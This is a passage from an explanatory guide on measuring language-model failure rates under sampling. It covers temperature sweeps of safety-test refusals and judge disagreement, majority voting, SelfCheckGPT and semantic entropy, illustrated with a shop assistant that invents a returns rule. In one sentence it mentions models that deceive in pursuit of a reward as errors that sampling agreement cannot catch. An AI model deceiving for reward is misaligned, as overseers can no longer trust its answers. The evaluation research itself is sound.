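| At T = 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| At T = 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| At T = 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Random draws cannot explain the flips at temperature 0, which must come from numerical variation or judge error. Larsen isolated judge error by looking only at requests whose five greedy replies were identical. The judge gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5, so at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 were judge error. If the judge gave mixed labels at the same rate on the other requests, judge error would account for about 51 of the 81. The judge ran at temperature 1, which probably increased its errors.

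The share of requests that flipped also depended on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, 27.3% of requests flipped at least once across all 20 replies when Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge, and 32% when Llama 3.1 70B was. The two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of the replies that both had labelled. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. In the most common disagreement, with 1,580 cases, Llama 3.1 70B labelled the reply a refusal and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled it partial compliance. Claude 3.5 Haiku also labelled more replies as full compliance, 2,915 compared with 1,955, and only 1,417 replies got that label from both judges.

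When Larsen kept only the replies on which the judges agreed, the share of requests that flipped fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The filter also removes borderline replies that reflect real variation in the model's behavior, so the drop doesn't measure judge error. Many flips were between refusal and partial compliance, and counting partial compliance as refusal reduced the average flip rate across the four models from 24.9% to 11.4%.

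More flips did not mean more harm, since full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of replies, compared with an average of roughly 6% over all four temperatures. A failure that becomes more common as the temperature falls is usually read as modal, but every model refused at least 78% of the time, so refusal was still the most common response. Larsen suggests that replies at high temperature may be less coherent and so fail to give the requested help.

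The kind of request may also matter. Copyright requests made up 112 of the 876, and the models complied with them 45.9% of the time. Those compliant replies were 5.9% of all replies and nearly all of the full compliance in the study. Many copyright requests ask a model to recite a text, which takes a long run of correct tokens, and a high temperature makes an error more likely. The average curve may therefore reflect temperature's effect on recitation more than its effect on compliance with requests for dangerous instructions.

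### Why a majority label hides rare failures

Larsen also used Llama 3.1 8B and the Llama judge to study how many replies a safety test needs. At temperature 0, a single reply's label matched the majority label of the five replies at that temperature 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one reply for greedy decoding and more for higher temperatures.

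This advice is sensible for finding the most common label, but not for measuring how often the model fails. Version C of the shop's assistant invents a returns rule in 0.2% of replies, so a single reply matches the majority label 99.8% of the time. With version B, which fails 20% of the time, a majority of five replies is correct in 94% of tests, and a majority of 25 is correct in more than 99.9%. Taking more samples makes the majority label more reliable, but the label doesn't show that one customer in five experiences a failure.

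Another limitation of the 98.7% is that it compares greedy replies only with other greedy replies, so it shows how well greedy decoding repeats itself. If customers use the assistant at temperature 0.7, their failure rate could be quite different.

Larsen comes closer to measuring the risk by calculating how many attempts a user would need to get full compliance. The median was two, but this covers only the 454 of 3,504 combinations of model and request that produced full compliance at least once in 20 replies. A combination with one such reply has an estimated rate of 5%, so the calculation can't represent anything rarer. A failure with a true rate of 0.2% would usually not appear in 20 replies, and if it did, its estimated rate would be at least 25 times too high.

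### Less repetition, more invented facts

Changing the temperature can replace one failure with another. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models to complete lists of facts, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. Each of the 95 questions had at most 15 correct answers, but the prompt introduced a list of 25. They labelled each item as correct, invented or a repeat of an earlier one.

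Ivgi and colleagues drew five lists per question at each of several temperatures from Pythia-12B, an older model not trained to follow instructions. As the temperature rose, the model repeated itself less, invented more and gave fewer correct answers. Other models showed the same trend, as did top-p sampling. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that sampling sometimes skips a correct fact in which the model has little confidence. Greedy decoding always picks a token with probability 0.51, but sampling at temperature 1 picks a different token almost half the time.

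The task makes part of this trade-off unavoidable, because once a model has named the five colours of the rings, it can fill the other 20 places only with repeats or wrong answers. Fewer repeats will therefore usually mean more invented answers. The model repeated and invented facts even when the prompt didn't ask for a particular number, but the researchers tested this only with greedy decoding.

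The model repeats itself and invents facts because it has run out of correct answers, and the temperature affects which of these failures the user sees. Repeats become less common as the temperature rises, so an investigator who counted only repeats would mistakenly blame greedy decoding. Invented facts become less common as it falls, so counting only those would lead the investigator to blame unlucky draws instead.

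Looping in reasoning models follows a similar pattern. Pipis and colleagues found that the OpenThinker3 models still produced much longer responses than their teacher model, even at temperatures where the looping had mostly stopped.

### Flat curves and sudden jumps

Several recent tests of factual errors found that temperature made almost no difference. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about little-known facts. For four recent open models, the share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of invented facts in longer conversations, also found a negligible effect. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), models writing Rust code recommended nonexistent packages 22% of the time. Temperature changed this rate only slightly and inconsistently, unlike in earlier work on Python and JavaScript.

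By the slope formula, a curve is flat if the failure almost always or almost never happens, or if failing and correct outputs have similar scores. An average over many questions can also be flat because accuracy improves on some questions and worsens on others. *Blind Men and the Elephant* used McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that changed in each direction. A non-significant result means that the two numbers were roughly equal, but both could still be large. These results suggest that changing the temperature won't lower the average error rate, but they don't show that any particular error is stable.

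A curve may also look flat because the developer took too few draws. In the worn-shoes example, halving the temperature raises the failure rate from 40% to 46.4%. She needs about 940 draws at each temperature to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 20 draws at each, she would probably see no clear change.

Top-p sampling can distort a temperature sweep because most software applies the temperature first and then chooses which tokens to keep. In the earlier returns example, "30", "14" and "90" have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With top-p at 0.85, the software never writes "90" at temperature 1. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, and at about 1.43 the combined probability of the first two tokens falls below 0.85. The software then keeps "90" as well, and its probability jumps from zero to 0.15.

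*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) studied this effect in eight models writing long texts. The researchers also tried choosing which tokens to keep at temperature 1 and only then changing the temperature, so that raising it couldn't add more. This helped top-p sampling partly or not at all, because top-p already keeps some tokens from the tail at temperature 1. For a sweep, the developer can avoid the jump by turning top-p off, but if her customers use top-p, she still has to measure the failure rate with it on.

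Users can't change the temperature of many hosted models, which makes a sweep impossible. Where they can, a sweep could cause failures that no customer would see at the default setting. For example, Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that temperatures below 1 may cause looping or worse performance.

### Reading the shape of a curve

The table lists possible causes of each shape and a check that helps tell them apart. The first three rows describe what happens as the temperature falls from 1 to 0.

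| Shape of the failure curve | Possible causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Falls towards zero | A rare failure that depends on unlikely tokens, or a common failure with many wordings | Count failures in repeated draws at the reference setting |
| Rises | A modal failure, a less common failure with one standard wording, or looping | Count failures at the reference setting, and look for repeated text in the cold replies |
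| Rises, then falls | Cooling removes rare correct openings first, then favours a correct opening over the failing one | Add temperatures in between, and compare next-token probabilities where the replies diverge |
| Flat near 0% or 100% | The failure almost never or almost always happens | Calculate upper and lower bounds from the number of draws |
| Flat in between | Similar scores for failing and correct outputs, opposite changes on different prompts, too few draws, or a service that ignores the setting | Plot each prompt separately, draw more replies, and ask for random numbers at temperature 0 |
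| Jumps suddenly | Top-p sampling lets in a new token | Repeat the sweep with top-p off |
| Falls while another failure rises | One weakness that produces different errors at different temperatures | Label every kind of error in the same set of replies |
| Changes shape with a different judge | Borderline replies or judge error | Have a person read the replies on which the judges disagree |

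## What does agreement between samples show?

If the shop's developer asks about the shoes 16 times and most of the replies give the same returns period, she knows that the model's answer is fairly stable and can estimate how often the model gives it. She needs a separate check to find out whether the answer is correct, because a model can repeat a mistake as reliably as a fact.

### Taking a vote

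Self-consistency means sampling several answers to a question and taking the most frequent one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to write out its working, sampled 40 replies to each question and counted the final answers. Google's PaLM-540B, then a leading model, solved 56.5% of the school maths problems in the GSM8K test with greedy decoding and 74.4% with self-consistency.

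"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" includes a question about a cyclist on a 60-mile trip who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find the distance between the stops. The greedy reply left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two sampled replies reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes: one subtracted both distances from 60, and the other worked out that the second stop was at mile 45. Voting compares only final answers, so both replies count towards 25. If a clear majority of samples contradicts the greedy reply, the greedy reply is a poor guide to what the model usually does.

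### What 16 draws can establish

The most common answer among the samples is an estimate of the model's most probable answer, and its share of the samples is an estimate of that answer's probability. Both estimates apply to the decoding setting that produced the samples, so the developer should sample at the reference setting. Wang and colleagues found that the most common answer's share was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low model confidence.

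Suppose the developer draws 16 replies. Nine give the invented 90-day rule, five give the correct 30-day rule and two refer the customer to staff. The invented rule appears in 56% of the sample, and the exact binomial bounds, each at 95% confidence, put its true rate between 33% and 77%. That rules out versions B and C of the assistant, which invent the rule in 20% and 0.2% of replies, and shows that the invented rule is a typical failure rather than a rare draw.

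She can't yet be sure that the invented rule is the most common reply. If the two rules were equally likely, the invented rule would still lead by at least 9 to 5 about 21% of the time among the 14 replies that state one of them. In version A, the invented rule is the most common reply (45%, against 35% for the correct rule), but it wins a 16-draw vote outright only 59% of the time.

The number of draws she needs depends on the gap between the two most common answers. It grows roughly as one divided by the square of the gap, as *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves, so halving the gap quadruples the number. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives an explicit guarantee. With K draws, m possible answers and a gap of γ, the vote finds the most common answer with probability at least

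1 − (m − 1) × e^(−Kγ²/2)

For version A, m is 3 and γ is 0.1, so about 740 draws guarantee a 95% chance. The formula is conservative, and a normal approximation suggests that about 210 would be enough. In practice, she doesn't know the gap beforehand. *BARS* (2026) presents a method for testing during sampling whether more draws are needed, and finds that a certified answer takes 100 to 1,000 times as many samples as an ordinary vote. Unless she needs to know which reply is most common, she will learn more per draw from the failure rate and its bounds.

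The winner's share is also too high on average, because luck helps decide which answer wins. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) gives an example with four answers whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The winner's share averages 67% with two draws and 54% with eight, although the most common answer's probability is 50%. Choosing the answer before counting avoids this bias, as the developer did here by looking for the 90-day rule from her log.

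If she has no specific answer in mind, she can count matching pairs instead. Her 16 replies form 120 pairs, of which 36 + 10 + 1 = 47, or 39%, give the same answer. This is an unbiased estimate of the chance that two new replies would agree. The probability of the most likely answer always lies between that chance and its square root, which here means between about 39% and 63%, before allowing for estimation error.

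### Why more votes cannot correct a modal error

As the number of draws grows, each answer's share approaches its probability, so the vote settles on the modal answer whether or not it is right. The table shows what happens with version A. (Ties and referrals to staff account for the rest of the first two rows.)

| Draws per vote | The correct rule wins | The invented rule wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 45% |
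| 16 | 26% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 99.98% |

If the shop added voting to make the assistant more reliable, a failure that affects 45% of customers would affect nearly all of them. In version B, voting would nearly eliminate the same failure. Voting is a decoding rule, so the developer would have to measure the failure rate again with voting in place.

With enough draws, a model's voting score on a benchmark equals the share of problems for which its most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling. Using other researchers' published samples, they compare it with coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct.

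| Test and model | Draws per problem | At least one correct sample | Correct vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 10,000 | 100% | 97% |
| MATH-500, Llama 3.2 1B | 256 | 88% | 45% |

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the vote stopped improving after about 64 draws. To benefit from the higher coverage, a system would need some way to recognise the correct sample. Like leak@k, coverage also counts lucky guesses. (A later section asks whether a model that keeps giving a wrong answer also has the right one.)

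The correct answer can be the most common one without appearing in a majority of samples. The Llama 3.2 model answered only 20% of the MATH-500 problems correctly in more than half of its samples, but its most common answer was correct on 45%. The correct answer won on the additional 25% of problems because the wrong answers were scattered. A winning share below half is therefore not in itself a sign of a mistake.

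A log that records only whether each reply was right or wrong usually isn't enough to work out which answer would have won a vote among the samples. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) proves this and recommends keeping the count of every answer. Four matching correct replies out of ten lose to six identical wrong replies but beat six wrong replies that all differ.

### When 10,000 draws are worth two

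Bay and Yearick also calculate that 10,000 draws per problem can be worth only about two independent ones. This applies to averages over a benchmark. Some problems are easier than others, so two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is ρ, then n attempts per problem have an effective sample size of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes. For the two Llama 3 models on GSM8K and a larger set of competition problems, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so the limit is between 1.6 and 2.5. If ρ = 1, the model always solves some problems and never solves the others, so a second attempt at the same problem adds no information.

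The developer would run into this limit if she tested 50 customer questions 20 times each and pooled the 1,000 replies. With ρ = 0.5, the 20 replies to each question count as only 1.9 independent replies. Her estimate of the average failure rate over all customers' questions would be about as precise as if she had asked 95 different questions once each. If she treated the 1,000 replies as independent, her margin of error would be less than a third of the correct size. Asking 1,000 different questions once each would avoid the problem.

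The limit doesn't apply when she repeats one fixed prompt, because every draw has the same difficulty and nothing else links the draws if the software samples independently. Bay and Yearick checked this with five separate sessions of 256 draws on each MATH-500 problem and found a leftover correlation of about 0.0007. Even with that correlation, 100 draws on one prompt would give as much information as about 94 independent ones, so the bounds for her question about the shoes still hold.

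### Testing a vote with fresh draws

A majority vote can be wrong because the model persistently gives the same wrong answer, or because a wrong answer with only a weak lead happened to win once. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, collected data that help separate these cases. They gave 150 recent competition maths questions to three open reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B) and took votes over 16 replies.

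The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 replies was correct in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, a correct answer was present 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). In the remaining cases, the model may still be able to produce a correct answer, because the 95% upper bound on the probability of an answer that doesn't appear in 16 draws is 17%.

The researchers then drew eight fresh replies from the same model. In 30.8% of the cases where the vote had been wrong, at least five of the eight replies repeated the wrong answer, which makes it a persistent error. In another 59.9%, no answer appeared five or more times. Many of these are probably closer to arbitrary errors, where the wrong answer changes from draw to draw.

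Correct votes were much more likely than wrong ones to be confirmed by fresh draws. Combining Ma and Zhang's percentages gives the share of votes that were wrong at each level of confirmation.

| Votes | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|
| All votes | 21.6% |
| At least five of eight fresh replies repeated the answer | about 9% |
| All eight repeated it | about 4% |

For these models and questions, strong agreement is good evidence that an answer is right. The last figure is uncertain because few wrong votes were unanimous.

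### When voting lowers accuracy on most questions

Agreement was a much worse guide in a test of two small, older models. For *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew about 64 replies to each of the 198 four-choice, graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. The table shows how often the most common answer was correct, with the number of questions in brackets.

| Share of the most common answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B |
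|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% (56) | 30.4% (79) |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% (83) | 33.3% (84) |
| 75% to 100% | 52.5% (59) | 28.6% (35) |

When at least three quarters of Llama's replies agreed, the answer was right 28.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Bahuguna tested a rule that accepted an answer early if eight replies mostly agreed and otherwise took the full vote. The rule used fewer samples but was no more accurate than always taking the full vote.

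Compared with a single reply, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were larger than the losses. This can happen with just ten questions. On six, the model gives the correct answer 15% of the time and one wrong answer more often, so voting cuts its accuracy to nearly zero. On two, the correct answer is the most common at 45%, so voting raises accuracy to nearly 100%. The model always gets the last two right. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on six of the ten questions but raises the average from 38% to about 40%.

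With four options, voting can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. A correct answer that isn't the most common has a probability below 50%, so voting can lower accuracy by at most 50 points. The most common answer can have a probability as low as about 25%, so when it is correct, voting can raise accuracy by up to about 75 points. Bahuguna's largest losses were 47 and 46 points, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

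The share of questions that got worse sounds more alarming than it is, because it counts a loss of one point the same as a loss of 47. It is also weak evidence about Llama, whose single replies were only slightly better than chance. A model that picked a favourite option at random for each question would have the wrong favourite 75% of the time. The Qwen result is stronger evidence, though Bahuguna couldn't extend the test to reasoning models within the budget.

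More capable models also make stable errors. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. When the researchers changed the questions without changing their meaning, 60% of the errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8. If a model is usually right, most of its high-agreement answers will be correct, but most of its errors can have high agreement too.

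### Why agreement is informative for some questions and not others

A wrong answer can get a large share of the votes only if the errors concentrate on it. Khanbayov and Kurban's rule is that if no single wrong answer receives more than 1/L of the wrong replies, any answer whose true probability is above 1/L must be correct. The threshold is one third, for example, when errors divide evenly between three wrong answers. If every error is the same, L is 1 and no level of agreement is enough to show that an answer is correct.

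This may help to explain the difference between the two tests. A maths problem has countless possible wrong answers, while a GPQA question has three, all designed to be plausible. But Bahuguna regards the failure of agreement on GPQA as unexplained, and the models in the two tests also differed greatly in ability. The developer can't calculate L for a new question without knowing the correct answer, so she would have to estimate L from similar questions she has already checked.

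Khanbayov and Kurban also showed that increasing agreement can make a model worse. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can read images, on its own majority answers to questions about charts. On types of chart not included in this training, its answers agreed more in all five runs, while the accuracy of single answers fell by 8.4 to 18.8 points.

Their experiments suggest that varying the prompt is a better test than resampling it. They drew the same data in eight visual styles, which should not affect the answer, and measured how well the model's greedy-decoded answers agreed. This predicted correctness better than agreement between eight samples from one image, by 0.10 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of correct answers above wrong ones. Changing the style can expose errors that depend on a particular presentation and persist under repeated sampling, but not errors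 the model makes in every style.

### Comparing free text

Voting requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy with numbers, and Wang and colleagues limited their method to questions with a fixed set of answers. They suggested it could extend to free text with a good way to measure whether two replies agree.

If replies aren't grouped by meaning, a common answer can lose because its votes are split among several wordings. In the same way, the two ways of refusing the worn shoes each lost to "Yes" under greedy decoding. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes this effect mathematically. The next section explains how to group replies by meaning.

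Voting can miss correct answers even when they are short. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to choose between answers sampled from Llama 3.1 8B. The program used each answer's frequency, length and closeness in meaning to the other answers, along with how coherent and similar the lines of reasoning behind it were. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it did better with 18 samples than voting did with 99. The program was trained on questions with known answers, so it used outside information about what correct answers look like. Its choice can be more accurate than the vote, but it doesn't estimate the model's most common answer.

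Long replies are also hard to compare as wholes, because two biographies may agree on a birthplace and disagree on a career. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) therefore checks one sentence at a time. It takes a main reply generated at temperature 0, draws 20 more at temperature 1 and measures how well they support each sentence of the main reply. In the simplest version, a language model is prompted to answer whether each sample supports the sentence. A "yes" scores 0, a "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5. The sentence's score is the average over the samples, so 19 "yes" answers and one "no" give a score of 0.05.

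The researchers tried four other ways to compare the texts. One measures how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample. Another writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers. A third uses a classifier trained to detect contradictions. The last builds a simple model of word frequencies from the samples, as a rough substitute for the original model's token probabilities.

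SelfCheckGPT was tested on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. SelfCheckGPT detected these sentences considerably better than methods that used GPT-3's token probabilities. The test shows that agreement between samples was useful for a 2022 model that often invented details, but users of current models don't see such a high error rate.

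SelfCheckGPT assumes that invented facts differ between samples, and it fails when they don't. In version A of the shop's assistant, 45% of samples would support the invented rule and 35% the correct one. The invented rule would score 0.55 and the correct rule 0.65, so the method would rate the correct rule as more likely to be invented.

A true detail can also get a high score. If it appears in the main reply but few samples mention it, the yes-or-no version treats the missing support like a contradiction. The classifier version partly avoids this by comparing only the scores for support and contradiction. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) checks individual facts instead of sentences, which helps when a sentence contains both true and false statements.

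### Checking the answer from outside

In Ma and Zhang's experiments, more samples from the same model seldom corrected a wrong vote. The researchers replaced the vote's answer only if at least six of eight new attempts agreed on a different one. This happened after 0.7% of wrong votes when the new attempts were ordinary replies, and after 17.8% when the model wrote Python programs to solve the problem and the researchers ran them. The programs corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none.

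A separate test with gpt-oss-20b suggests that the benefit came from running the programs. The researchers either ran the same programs or asked the model to predict what they would print. Running them raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while the predictions never changed an answer. Only five questions were involved, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A program can also run without errors but solve the wrong problem, so it is only a partly independent check.

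The shop's developer has a simpler check, because she can read the returns policy. Her 16 replies show that customers will often see the 90-day rule, but she needs the policy to know that the rule is wrong. She would need it even if all 16 replies had given the 90-day rule.

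## What does semantic entropy add?

Unlike a vote among samples, semantic entropy works on free text and uses every answer, not just the most common one. It measures how much a model's sampled replies differ in meaning. The score is zero if all the replies mean the same thing, and it rises as they split into more meanings and spread more evenly across them. The shop's developer could use it to search thousands of customer questions for those the assistant answers inconsistently. She would still have to read the replies to find out which are wrong.

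### From ten replies to one score

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe the standard method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They draw ten replies at temperature 1 and group them by meaning. Two replies belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. The question matters because "Paris" alone states nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris".

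A program sorts the replies one at a time. It compares each reply with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches. Another language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, judges whether one reply entails another. The program then calculates the entropy:

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c and the sum covers all the groups. The simpler version of the method, discrete semantic entropy, uses each group's share of the replies as its probability. If the ten replies form groups of 7, 2 and 1, then

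SE = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

Semantic entropy is measured in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten replies with the same meaning score 0, and ten with different meanings score ln 10 (about 2.30). Unlike the share of replies that give the most common answer, the score also depends on how the remaining replies divide. If seven of ten replies match, the entropy is 0.61 when the other three agree with one another and 0.94 when all three differ.

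The other version weights each reply by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, a kind of average probability per token. Multiplying all the probabilities together would give long replies tiny weights. The program then adds up the weights in each group and divides each sum by the total for all groups. Suppose the weight is 0.8 for each reply in the group of seven, 0.6 for each in the group of two, and 0.4 for the single reply. The groups' totals are then 5.6, 1.2 and 0.4, their shares are 77.8%, 16.7% and 5.6%, and the entropy is 0.65. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this adjustment for length has little theoretical justification. In their tests, the two versions performed about equally well.

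To estimate a failure rate, the developer should use the unweighted share of her samples that fail. Likely replies already appear more often among her samples, so weighting replies by their probability would count it twice.

### The same score for a common failure and a rare one

Suppose the developer's ten replies form groups of 7, 2 and 1, and one group contains the invented 90-day rule. For each group, the table shows the exact binomial bounds on the failure rate, each at 95% confidence, if that group is the one with the invented rule.

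| Replies with the invented rule | Semantic entropy | Bounds on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.80 | 39% to 91% |
| 2 of 10 | 0.80 | 4% to 51% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.5% to 39% |

The entropy is the same in every row because it depends only on the sizes of the groups. It measures spread, so it can't distinguish a failure that most customers see from one that few see.

A low score is just as ambiguous, because it can come from an assistant that is usually right or one that is usually wrong. Versions A, B and C of the assistant have entropies of 1.05, 0.69 and 0.11, calculated from their true rates. The score falls along with the failure rate across these versions, but an assistant that invented the rule 97.8% of the time, referred customers to staff 2% of the time and gave the correct rule 0.2% of the time would also score 0.11.

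The developer therefore has to label the groups. Sorting the samples saves her some work, because she can label a whole group at once if its members really mean the same thing. The share of samples in failing groups then estimates the failure rate, and she no longer needs the entropy for that prompt.

The score also depends on the decoding setting. A lower temperature usually makes replies more alike, but it can also make them more varied. In the worn-shoes example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the entropy from 0.67 to 0.69 because acceptances and refusals become more evenly balanced.

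### What the original evaluation measured

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of five question sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and school maths, and six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They withheld the background passages that came with some questions, because the models made too few mistakes when given them. For each question they drew one extra reply at temperature 0.1, treated it as the model's answer, and checked whether the entropy of the other ten replies predicted that it was wrong.

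They scored the predictions by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
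| Plain entropy, without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

Plain entropy did worse because it treats two wordings of the same answer as different answers. It is therefore high when a model consistently gives the same answer but words it in many ways.

The method is meant to detect only arbitrary errors, which the researchers call confabulations, a word that other papers define differently. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes answer "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRAS G12D". The method is not meant to detect errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a misconception, reasons in a systematically flawed way or deceives in pursuit of a reward. The test still counted every wrong answer, including the consistent ones, so the researchers regard 0.790 as a lower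 bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors. They also take the result as evidence that such errors were common. That conclusion applies to models from 2023 answering from memory, and later models behave differently.

### How grouping errors change the score

Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some replies gave only the year, 1998, and others gave the full date, 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but not the reverse, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a likely error. The shop's assistant could trigger the same false alarm if some of its replies were "30 days" and others were "30 days from delivery".

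The order of the replies can also change the entropy, as Li and Du (2026) explain in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. Suppose the judge accepts "a month" as equivalent to both "30 days" and "31 days", but doesn't accept those two as equivalent. If "a month" comes first, the other replies both join its group, and the entropy is zero. If "30 days" comes first, "a month" joins it and "31 days" starts a new group, so the entropy is 0.64. Li and Du avoid this by letting a reply belong partly to several groups.

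Some researchers replace entailment with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026), for example, groups replies whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.75. But two contradictory statements can have similar embeddings, as Li and Du point out. A reply that promises 30 days and one that promises 90 might then fall into the same group, which would hide the failure the developer is looking for. If she already knows that the number of days matters, she can avoid this problem by sorting replies by that number.

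### Correcting for meanings that ten draws miss

A meaning with probability 10% is absent from ten draws 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Missing meanings make discrete semantic entropy too low on average, as McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) show in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. One of their solutions uses the replies that are alone in their group. If f₁ of n replies are alone, the chance that the next reply will have a new meaning is about f₁/n. The meanings already seen then have a combined probability of about C = 1 − f₁/n. The corrected entropy is

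SE = −Σ C·p × ln(C·p) / [1 − (1 − C·p)ⁿ]

where p is a group's share of the replies. Multiplying by C leaves room for unseen meanings. The divisor is the chance that a group with probability C·p appears at least once in n draws, so the groups that were lucky to appear count for more. For groups of 7, 2 and 1, C is 0.9 and the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.00.

McCabe and colleagues added a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on how strongly the replies entail one another, and generally used the larger estimate. They compared scores from 10 replies with those from 100 replies on five models and four sets of questions. Their correction reduced the mean squared error in all 20 combinations. For Gemma-2-9B on biomedical questions, the error fell from 1.64 to 0.78. They also found that estimating just the number of meanings flagged wrong answers at least as well as many more complicated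 methods.

No such correction can reveal what the missing meanings are. When all ten replies agree, no reply is alone in its group, so C is 1 and the ecologists' formula still gives zero. With version C of the assistant, every reply gives the correct rule in 80% of sets of ten, so the developer would usually get a score of zero and see no sign of the invented rule.

### When every reply gives the same wrong answer

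Zero entropy is more misleading when the samples agree on a wrong answer. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer correctly. They started with questions each model had answered correctly in all six attempts, one greedy and five at temperature 0.5. They then added ordinary text to the prompt, such as a student's request for help with a school project, and collected the questions the model now got wrong.

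They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the next most likely token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the measure, the model and the set of questions, 9% to 43% of the errors counted as confident. With semantic entropy, the share for Mistral-7B was 11.2% on TriviaQA and 20.0% on Natural Questions, two sets of factual questions. For the version trained to follow instructions, it was 22.8% and 31.2%.

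These errors had entropy below the threshold, but not necessarily zero. Simhi and colleagues also used a different formula, which averages the groups' negative log-probabilities without weighting them by size. For ten answers split into groups of 7, 2 and 1, it gives 1.42 instead of 0.80, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

The researchers repeated the semantic entropy test on the Mistral models at temperature 0.5 to check that the confident errors didn't depend on sampling at temperature 1. Even more of the errors were confident. This is expected because a lower temperature usually reduces variation among wrong answers as well as right ones, but it shows that confident errors persist at a setting closer to common use.

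The confident errors also tended to recur when the prompt changed. For each pair of prompts, the researchers took the questions with confident errors under at least one prompt and calculated the share with confident errors under both. On Natural Questions, this share averaged 13% to 27%, depending on the model, compared with 4% to 10% for random sets of errors of the same size. The confident errors were therefore not just random noise in the certainty scores.

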